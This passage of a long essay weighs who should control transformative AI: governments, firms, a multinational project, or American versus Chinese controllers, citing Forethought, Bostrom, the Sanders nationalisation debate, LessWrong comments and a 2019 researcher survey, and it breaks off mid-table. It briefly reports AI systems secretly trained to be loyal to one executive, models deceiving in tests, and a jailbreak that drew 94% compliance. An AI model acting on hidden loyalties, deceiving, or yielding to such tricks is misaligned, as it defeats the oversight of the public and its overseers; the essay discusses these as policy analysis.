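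3. With that decisive strategic advantage, the project would determine what happened to the world. It could hand power back, but only if it chose to, so it would be a world government in practice.
4. Nobody designed company structures to hold political power, and nobody has tested them at it. An AGI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make him an autocrat. Even if the company's own rules held, power would lie with its largest shareholders, who represent a small part of society.

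Democracy is the best approach to political power that anyone has tried, and governments have a better claim than companies to exercise that power. So the more seriously we take the possibility that transformative AI will give political power to whoever controls it, the more attractive a government-led project becomes.

Forethought holds this conclusion weakly and published the note as unfinished work. It claims only that the scenario makes government leadership more desirable than it would otherwise be, and it leaves out many other considerations. The scenario depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, and nobody knows whether that would happen.

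The most important caveat is that a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. Its home government starts with far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. No one at home has that power over a government project. Other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to get a copy of the model, but Forethought doesn't count on this working.

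This caveat could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a government-led project has a 20% chance of ending up in charge of the world, and a 30% chance of ruling autocratically if it does. The overall risk of autocracy is then 6%. A firm has worse internal checks, so suppose it has an 80% chance of ruling autocratically if it ends up in charge, but only a 5% chance of ending up there. Its overall risk is 4%, which makes the firm look safer.

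Forethought replies that the state would probably intervene before a firm became that powerful. The result would still be a government project, but officials would have set it up in a hurry and without other countries. If this late seizure had a 15% chance of leading to world rule, and such rule were autocratic half the time, it would add 7.5 percentage points to the firm's total, bringing it to 11.5%. Starting with a government project would then look safer. These numbers are all invented, but they show that the disagreement is at least as much about what a late government takeover would look like as about how well company boards behave.

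### One Western project or several

A government that took charge might merge the leading laboratories into one. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what that would change. A single project wouldn't have to belong to the state, but they expect it to work very closely with the US government.

Racing gives Western firms a reason to neglect safety, and a merger would end the race between them. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the merged project could still compete and regulation could slow separate firms. A monopoly would also remove the reasons competitors have to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

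The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution near the end. But a large project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or even blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians created to beat China would also be politically harder to pause.

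Centralisation should make it easier to protect the model's weights from theft, because there would be fewer security systems to defend and more government help. It would also create a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't provide or require strong security at several firms, though they say they aren't experts on this.

They worry mainly about concentration of power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to detect a model secretly trained to serve a particular person. The project would also be closer to the White House than any one of several firms would be, because the president would have to divide their attention among the firms.

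A government could try to solve this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting what the project may do with its money. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government could reverse these policies. A firm in a competitive market, by contrast, has to sell good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

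They conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall, but they are very unsure and warn against confidence that it would be good. Their conclusion depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%, which is lower than many other people's. Someone who puts it at 50% would care much more about a few extra months for testing, and might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to get them. The conclusion would also change if China lacked the computing power to respond.

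Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think the debate is pointless because rising costs will force the laboratories to merge anyway. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs. A state could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead, for instance by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. They think how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are.

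### A company with owners around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more private companies build AGI under government regulation, with shares open to people, pension funds and states everywhere. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. The host government could block dangerous products or halt development until a company met safety standards, but it would give up the option of nationalising the company.

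Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the race model described earlier, says that the current situation roughly resembles his proposal. He uses the proposal partly to argue against nationalisation, which would move further away from it. He argues that property law is older and better tested than a new institution for AGI would be. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would have a personal reason to defend the arrangement, and foreign rivals would have an alternative to sabotage or an all-out race.

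Bostrom also disputes the idea that public ownership is automatically fairer. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a US government project excludes the other 95.8%. He uses the Gini coefficient to compare the options. It is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. If 4.2% of people share a project equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is $1-0.042$, or about 0.96. He estimates that the world's existing share ownership is more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

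This comparison depends on which people it includes. Among Americans alone, Bostrom's idealised national project would have a coefficient of zero, while the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's public shares. An American who cares about equality at home could therefore accept his figures and still prefer nationalisation.

Owning shares also doesn't guarantee much say in how a firm is run. In Bostrom's illustration, founder shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If founder shares made up 1% of all shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says votes as well as profits should ideally be widely spread, but founders have an obvious reason to resist this.

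The promise not to nationalise is another weak point. A government would be tempted to seize a company with enormous profits, few employees and military importance. Bostrom thinks such a company might be more vulnerable than today's defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying and by placing factories in important political districts. He suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and cryptographic keys that would let a large enough group of countries switch off the company's machines if the host country broke its promise.

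Bostrom's comparison understates a drawback of these protections. A firm is unlikely to become a world government largely because its state can seize it, and his scheme deliberately makes seizure difficult. The foreign keys would replace some of this check if the system's controllers couldn't disable them. Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Officials might then have to work inside the company or help run it as a partner, which would bring the scheme closer to the state control it is supposed to avoid.

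Bostrom gives a good reason not to assume that a state project would be democratic. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vice-president Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. An AGI project run by the security services might be just as secret, whereas a listed company has to disclose a good deal about itself.

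### The American dispute over nationalisation

Political arguments in 2026 have been at least as much about money and fairness as about world government. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US Senator Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and pay money to Americans, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. The government would get votes and equal representation on each company's board.

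Sanders gives two reasons for his AI sovereign wealth fund plan. He argues that the public should share the wealth from AI because developers trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He also argues that a handful of billionaires shouldn't decide the future of such an important technology. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both goals but prefers a different way to reach them.

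With half the seats on a board, the government could block a decision but would need at least one more vote to force one through. The plan would thus leave the firms' managers in charge of daily operations. It might compromise the government as a regulator, because a state that owns half of a company loses money when it delays the company's next product.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't make a profit, which makes it hard to pay the public anything. Sanders answered that the public couldn't lose money because it would get the shares for free. That addresses the risk of a loss but not where the payments would come from if the companies never made a profit. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to become law.

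*No One Can Control the Future*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks the moral argument on the grounds that everyone builds on past culture and that influence does not create ownership. The LPE Project, a website on law and political economy that supports the plan, replies that the models would be worthless without the public's data. I think this supports some payment, but not the American public's claim to half the shares. Chips and electricity are just as necessary, and much of the training data came from people in other countries, who would get nothing.

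Reason also warns that state ownership could protect today's leaders from competition. In the 2010s many people wanted Washington to regulate Facebook as a public utility because they thought its dominance would last. Such regulation might have made that dominance permanent, but without it the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. The example is a fair warning about confident predictions, but it is less relevant if AI can improve itself, because a temporary lead could then grow.

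Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the firms outright, and "soft" nationalisation through shares or profit-sharing, which the Trump administration has discussed with the firms. He argues that competition in markets shows which ideas work, and that government ownership would make officials choose the winning firms and technical methods. He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which could spread the wealth and limit familiar harms without giving the state a stake. These measures offer little protection against a firm with a decisive strategic advantage, so his case is most convincing to people who think such an advantage is unlikely.

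Another objection is that government ownership could put off customers abroad. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese firm Huawei. After the June order, a foreign customer might reply that private ownership hadn't protected access to American models either.

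Some on the left want more than Sanders does. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating effects on people's livelihoods can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair to them. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take the companies without paying for them. He wrote it after readers mistook his earlier column for a call to bail out the industry. Some of them were thinking of the large sums France paid to nationalise companies in the 1980s.

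Ackerman distrusts the people in charge. He points to a senior Anthropic researcher who keeps working on AI despite putting the chance that it will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He also objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which he says regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. His summary of the bill is hostile, but he is reasonable to complain that a company shouldn't decide how much danger everyone else must accept.

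Ackerman proposes to use the Defense Production Act to nationalise AI. According to Bostrom, this law lets the president make firms disclose their capabilities and put government orders first, sometimes at controlled prices. These powers are considerable but fall short of ownership. Ackerman is also alarmed that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but nationalisation would probably put security agencies in charge of it. He sees the issue as one of popular sovereignty, so his proposal works only if voters can control those agencies.

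Sam Altman, who has a stake in the question as chief executive of OpenAI, said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### A project owned by several governments

The main alternative to control by firms or by a single government is a multinational project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively argues that this would be better than a US government project, regulated firms or a project run by the United Nations. The proposal has two aims that are hard to combine: to give the developers a temporary monopoly, so they have time to slow down when the systems become dangerous, and to protect against any single country taking control.

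The proposed "Intelsat for AGI" is modelled on Intelsat, which gave its member countries votes in proportion to their investment and use. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The other founders, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would share 15%. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop AGI under contract.

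The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AGI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the eight other founders. If it relied only on founders for votes, it would need all eight, because the nine together hold just 67% of the votes.

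A voting rule can't stop the host from seizing the machines. Forethought therefore suggests giving every founder's leadership access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the group.

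The United States might accept such limits because it would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold equipment that American chip production depends on. Forethought admits that such threats are far from today's politics, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe they are about to lose all influence. The shutdown of Fable 5 may have made this easier to imagine. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI after losing access to it as a side effect of US domestic policy.

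Forethought's earlier note on world government would limit the coalition to democracies. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The note also recommends fixing each country's voting power in advance, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. However, fixed shares could become very unrepresentative as populations changed.

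Hadshar and Davidson's objections to a single project apply here too. Involving more governments would make a dictatorship harder to establish, but the project would still be a monopoly, with even more bureaucracy. Forethought lists slow decisions, poor management and abuse of power among its main hesitations, and acknowledges that regulated private development might do better on these points.

Bostrom thinks a treaty organisation would take too long to set up if AGI is close, would need a lot of public money, and would struggle to keep secrets because its staff would come from many countries. He concedes that other governments might find it more legitimate than an American company, and that they could avoid paying US tax on their share of the profits.

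No version of the project would automatically prevent a rival project. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse to allow that. Countries that didn't join but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access, some equity and a promise that the members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. China might not believe the promise. In Intelsat's time, the Soviet Union developed a rival system, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries.

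## Arguments for American and for Chinese controllers

Comparing American and Chinese controllers also means comparing political systems. An American firm and the American government work under the same constitution, while a Chinese controller would work under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which faces no competitive elections. People who argue about this usually compare the two governments and assume that each country's firms will follow their government's lead.

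### The case for an American controller

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out the American case in full. Anthropic competes with Chinese firms and would gain from most of what it recommends. It wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a law against distillation attacks, in which a firm uses fraudulent accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. It also wants the US government to promote American AI abroad.

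Anthropic mainly fears lasting repression. Its chief executive had already pointed out that dictators depend on people who may refuse to carry out orders, and the paper describes how China is reducing that dependence. In Xinjiang, home of the Uyghur minority, state security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. China also exports such tools to other autocrats. Better AI would make the tools cheaper and more pervasive, and a government that no longer needed human enforcers could be very hard to remove.

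The military argument is that a government could, within weeks, start using a model's new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drones. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces already buy civilian AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese state would have had first use of it.

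Anthropic also argues that Chinese firms take less care over safety. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common trick for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. However, the center belongs to one of the governments being compared. Refusing malicious requests is also only part of safety, because a model could refuse them all and still pursue aims that nobody gave it.

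The paper ends with two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to exist. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster at home and sells cheap AI services across poorer countries, which gives the party influence there. Neither scenario includes an American government that misuses its lead, which is the possibility that advocates of American control most need to address.

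### Objections from people who vote in neither country

Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither the US nor China, asked why AGI controlled by the US government (USG) should be any better for an outsider than AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The question appeared in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI risk.

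Erich Grunewald gave one of the best replies, which doesn't depend on whose values are better. He argued that Chinese censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions, as it did with the origins of COVID. American voters, judges, journalists and nonprofits could also press a government project to behave responsibly, or stop someone from using an early AGI to seize power. Another commenter answered that leading laboratories in both countries publish little.

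Several commenters disputed the idea that America would treat the rest of the world better. One said that Americans tend to regard their values as universal, whereas a Chinese system might be content to leave foreigners to ways it considers inferior, so an American AGI is more likely to lead to one power ruling the world. Another commenter, robo, accepted that Americans think this way but saw an advantage in it, because they at least argue about what they owe other countries. Robo's impression, from a handful of conversations in China, was that people there were puzzled that anyone would have a policy other than putting their own country first.

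Others questioned whether Western and Chinese values differ as much as people assume. One cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which used surveys from 87 countries and found more support for personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression in Japan than in the United States or Britain. The difference between Asia and the West disappeared once he accounted for education and access to knowledge. This undermines arguments about "Asian values", but it doesn't strengthen the case for CCP control, because the party can ignore what its citizens value.

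Commenters also disagreed about which country would share the wealth more equally. One expected China to, because American productivity gains have gone mostly to the rich. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and prefers to put money into strategic industries. Wagner thought that if AI took people's jobs, America would be more likely to change course because it holds elections.

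The most serious objection in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is that American checks on power might not survive. A commenter called sanyer argued that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and voters who are supposed to restrain them. A commenter called mako yass found this implausible because the plotters would need a team of excellent researchers who were all willing to do something illegal and obviously evil, trusted one another not to cheat, and could keep it secret from the state. sanyer answered that the researchers could themselves be AI systems, which a chief executive could order to make later systems secretly loyal to him. If so, automating AI research removes one of the checks that the case for American control relies on.

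### Whether an authoritarian government would be more careful

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 essay by a citizen of a US ally, answers Anthropic by arguing that the CCP's fear of losing power could make it cautious. The author had assumed that an American lead was better until hearing an interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. A party preoccupied with its own survival would see a data centre full of geniuses as an invasion. Someone who distrusts the party's motives therefore has more reason to expect it to stop a rogue system.

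The essay offers some evidence that China will accept slower progress. China has refused to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even though the United States lifted its ban, and the Chinese government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Neither decision shows much fear of rogue AI, since the first helps Chinese chipmakers and the second helps keep workers content. But both suggest that China won't sacrifice every other goal to win a race.

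China may also be slower than the United States to notice the danger. An American engineer can take a worrying test result to the press, while a Chinese engineer would have to report it privately to officials, who might not understand it or might be afraid to pass on bad news. The essay compares this to Chernobyl. A reader of the essay raised a different problem, which is that the party may conclude that AI enforces loyalty better than people do and then want more of it.

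*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, by an Australian writer, argues that any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, because the United States is ahead today, and that both sides would then cut corners. An American lead could be wide enough to leave time for safety work, though the Americans might not use that time. But China would probably have merged its projects under the state to get ahead, which would reduce racing inside the country.

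It also matters how many people in each country work on AI safety. Wagner argued on LessWrong that China had few researchers thinking about superintelligence and no obvious equivalents of the Western institutes that study it. Mitchell Porter replied with a May 2024 report from Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China. Concordia had counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and 11 main research groups. So China did have such research, but less of it than the West.

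The scoring formula from earlier shows how much safer the Chinese government would have to be for this argument from caution to succeed. The table uses invented inputs, with $U=10$ for both governments and $k$, the chance that checks hold, at 0.2 for China. The values are for an aligned system. The last column gives the American chance of keeping the system safe below which a Chinese government certain to keep it safe would score higher.

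| Observer | Value under the US government | Value under the Chinese government | American chance of safety must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ($k=0.7$; $B$ is 80 for the US and 60 for China) | 59 | 20 | 34% |
| Outsider ($k=0.7$; $B$ is 40 for both) | 31 | 16 | 52% |
| Outsider who doubts that American checks protect foreigners ($k=0.4$; $B$ is 40 for both) | 22 | 16 | 73% |

An American with these inputs would need to be very pessimistic about American safety to prefer China. The second outsider could change her mind much more easily, because American courts and elections benefit her less.

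### The Chinese government's case and third countries

In public, Chinese officials argue that no small group of countries should control transformative AI, and they don't claim that role for Beijing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should stay under human control and serve everyone as an international public good, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

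A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the organisation he had proposed, known as WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called it China's answer to the call of the Global South. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so it speaks for the Chinese government, one of the candidates compared here. The newsletter AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* reports that Xi also praised open-source AI and objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far. That objection was clearly aimed at American export controls.

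The argument from fairness is strong. The United States claims the right to decide which countries may buy advanced chips, and its June order against Anthropic cut off foreign users who had no say in it. A government that depends on American models has reason to want an alternative. At the same conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a say, a principle that counts against a Chinese controller as much as an American one.

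WAICO is a weak substitute for that seat. It is headquartered in Shanghai, and Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as independent of the UN system, so it doesn't provide UN-centred control. Its leadership and governance were still unsettled in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). China also hasn't offered to let WAICO's members decide what Chinese laboratories build.

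Open weights are a more tangible offer, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. But they give that country no say over the next model. Anthropic objects that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model and use it for attacks. It also reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, though some were still publishing strong ones in late 2026.

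WAICO's founders include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya, Pakistan and Russia, but no major Western democracy. Eight more countries joined soon after. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, says WAICO gives the Global South more representation and voice. According to AI Central, a June study of existing AI governance bodies found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. China, by contrast, promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years. A government can want those places and cheap models without wanting the CCP to control transformative AI.

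People outside the two governments disagree too. In *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a Chinese machine-learning practitioner active among dissidents abroad fears that AGI will be the most powerful tool of government ever made and sees the Zero-COVID policy as a preview of it. The Chinese government's claim to speak for the excluded is hard to reconcile with its treatment of its own citizens, who can't vote it out.

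The Australian writer tried to check whether a preference for America was more than loyalty to friends and a familiar culture. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, the writer concedes that most people might live fairly well under a CCP with superintelligence. If nobody could overthrow the party, it might have less reason to police speech, although authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed once they felt secure. The writer still prefers an American lead because a plural society is more likely to keep improving its moral ideas. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but holds free elections, which suggests that the party, rather than Chinese culture, is the obstacle to such a society.

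One commenter leaned slightly towards a Chinese future, partly because they thought the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment was more common in the West. A researcher replied with a survey in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. The researcher warned that online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable.

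### Political systems and present leaders

Some of the disagreement on LessWrong came from comparing American institutions with Chinese leaders. Courts, elections and a free press are parts of a system of government that can outlast a bad leader, while Xi's interest in equality and Donald Trump's disregard for limits on his power are traits of individual leaders. A commenter called Afterimage pointed out this mismatch and compared the two leaders directly, finding neither clearly better for people outside both countries.

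Afterimage thought the best argument for America was that Trump's term would end within four years and someone more ethical might follow. This works only if the transition to transformative AI is slow or comes late, because a president who controlled such a system might not have to leave. Another commenter thought earlier administrations, even with overwhelming power, might have kept behaving democratically out of bureaucratic habit, but that the present one was actively weakening the limits on what it could do.

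A new president may also change American foreign policy less than outsiders hope. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* finds a good deal of continuity between presidents, citing support for Israel under both Joe Biden and Trump. A foreigner who objects to American conduct abroad is therefore objecting partly to the system. Elections still make it easier for Americans to correct a leader who harms them at home, and this part of the case for American control depends least on who is president.

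### When both candidates are firms

The public does not elect a company's managers, so the argument from elections applies to firms only through the governments that regulate them. The argument about repression is also weaker for firms than for governments, because firms have no secret police. But it applies fully to a Chinese firm if the state can take over the firm's AI system at will, which depends on how independent the firm is.

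Courts, journalists and staff protests still matter. Wagner asked whether employees of Chinese laboratories had ever resigned over safety or resisted military work, as Google's staff did over the Pentagon's Project Maven. He also argued that the leaders of American laboratories had published detailed and generous visions of what AI should do for people, while DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals had published nothing comparable. Such visions are easy to publish, and another commenter strongly suspected that an AGI under Sam Altman's control would not respect democracy.

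Safety tests are the most direct evidence about firms, and they don't all favour the Americans. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* reports a comparison of open models in which the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived least often, in 14.5% of cases. The only American models compared, OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, deceived in 47% and 59% of cases. Those weren't OpenAI's best models, so the result is weak evidence about the systems most likely to become AGI. The essay still argues that American laboratories put more time and care into safety.

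Firms within one country also differ, so someone comparing two particular firms learns more from their records than from their nationality. A commenter on LessWrong observed that the company that disrupted the market by giving its models away was Chinese, although people associate such openness with America.

### What the two countries are competing over

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, distinguishes three views of how the rivalry could shape AI's values. Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wants American values to prevail. He doesn't rank the possible controllers, but each view favours a different kind.

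In the *breakaway dominance* scenario, the first country to make a decisive breakthrough spreads its values across the world, as Britain did after its industrial revolution. The controller's nationality then matters a great deal, and an observer who prefers American values should back the fastest American candidate, currently a firm. Drexel doubts that either country will get far enough ahead. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones, at a fraction of the cost.

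The second view, *encoded values*, holds that people build their values into a technology and spread them by selling it. Chinese rules require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and Drexel says Washington has no equally clear idea of what democratic AI should do. On this view, an American controller is preferable only if it builds products that support democracy, and Drexel thinks some American products already weaken it. As a warning, he cites the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control and China turned into a tool of surveillance and censorship.

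Under *emergent control regimes*, rivals gradually agree on limits because each benefits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Governments look like better controllers than firms in this case because only governments can sign treaties. Which country is ahead matters less. Drexel values such agreements partly as a way for America to gain an advantage. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 helped to create the International Atomic Energy Agency and also pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad.

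Drexel thinks all three may hold in different areas of AI, and that American policy focuses far too much on the first. If he is right, much of the public argument about who should win assumes the least likely kind of victory.

### Whether "us or them" makes a race more likely

Grunewald pointed out that hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI 3 to 6 months after America or 6 to 12 months after. A policy that delays China therefore gives America a few extra months, which are a benefit only if America uses them for safety.

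Anthropic expects a longer American lead to reduce the pressure on everyone, because American firms rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate when Chinese models are close behind. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, because a leading team that knows the size of its lead sets its safety level equal to that lead divided by the teams' enmity. But a campaign to win the lead may also increase the enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level stays at 0.5.

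The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy has already made matters worse, because export controls have kept China out of serious work on shared safety rules. If each side believes that the first to reach AGI will dominate the other, each has a reason to attack the other's data centres before that happens. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. The essay notes that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though he now supports strict export controls.

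Anthropic replies that a large American lead gives China more reason to cooperate on safety, and says it supports talks with Chinese experts. A government that is falling behind might instead suspect that any safety agreement was meant to keep it behind. Nobody has tested either prediction with a technology this powerful.

Fear of China is also an odd reason to hurry if China is as far behind as Anthropic says. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and it says that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying American models. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* compares hurrying under these conditions to a tow truck accelerating so that the car it is pulling won't catch up. Anthropic proposes stopping the copying and the smuggling of chips, which would protect the American lead without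 requiring American firms to go faster.

One commenter on LessWrong asked how much safer an American AGI would have to be than a Chinese one to justify a race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if America builds AGI and 22% if China does. If racing raised the American figure above 22%, an American win would be more dangerous than the Chinese win the race was meant to prevent.

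## What AI researchers say about all four candidates

Most of the arguments so far come from executives, policy writers and forum commenters. AI researchers' views also matter because every candidate would need researchers to build the system. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), researchers rated American and Chinese firms, governments and armed forces on a single scale. They did so in September and October 2019, before Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek existed, so the ratings show only what researchers thought at the time.

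### How far they trusted each candidate

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general conferences on machine learning. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Compared with the people who didn't reply, they were more likely to work at universities and had fewer citations.

Respondents imagined that an organisation could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and said how much they would trust it to do so "in the best interests of the public". The options were 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organisations drawn at random from a longer list, so between 99 and 134 people rated each firm or government. Only researchers working in the United States or China could be asked about the two countries' militaries, which received 60 and 66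 ratings.

The table gives the average ratings overall, and separately for people who took their first degree in the United States and people who took it in China.

| Organisation | All respondents | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| US military | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Chinese military | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
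| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Across all respondents, none of these organisations scored as high as 2, which means "a fair amount" of trust. The US government scored much higher than the Chinese government, but still slightly below "not too much".

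Western firms' scores varied widely, so their average is a poor guide to how any one firm compares with a Western government. OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google all scored well above the US government, while Facebook, now Meta, scored below it and about level with the Chinese firms. OpenAI's score may partly reflect its origins as a non-profit, since it had announced its move to a partly for-profit structure only six months before the survey.

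Ratings also varied by government. Respondents gave the government of the country where they did their research an average of 1.33, and those with a first degree from Europe gave 1.64. The European Union scored 1.98, about twice the US government's score, though respondents may have taken "EU" to include European universities as well as its governing bodies. A European state might therefore have been a more popular Western candidate than the United States if it had been able to build the technology.

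The United Nations scored 1.74. Intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored 2.08, and non-governmental scientific associations scored highest, at 2.12. These results give some support to the multinational projects discussed earlier. But these organisations had little part in developing AI, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so respondents had much less evidence of how they might misuse it.

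The low scores for the militaries are consistent with what researchers said about military work. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed other researchers working on military logistics. A government that took over a laboratory might keep most of its staff or lose many of them, depending on what it asked them to build. People don't always carry out threats to resign, but resignation is one of the few checks on a controller that researchers could apply themselves.

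### The difference a first degree makes

The split by country of first degree is the most direct evidence that researchers' rankings vary with their background. US-educated researchers rated the US government 0.94 points higher than the Chinese government, while China-educated researchers rated the Chinese government 0.30 points higher than the US government.

The next table summarizes the ratings for the four candidates. The figures for firms are simple averages, taken separately for the seven Western and three Chinese companies.

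| Candidate | All respondents | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|
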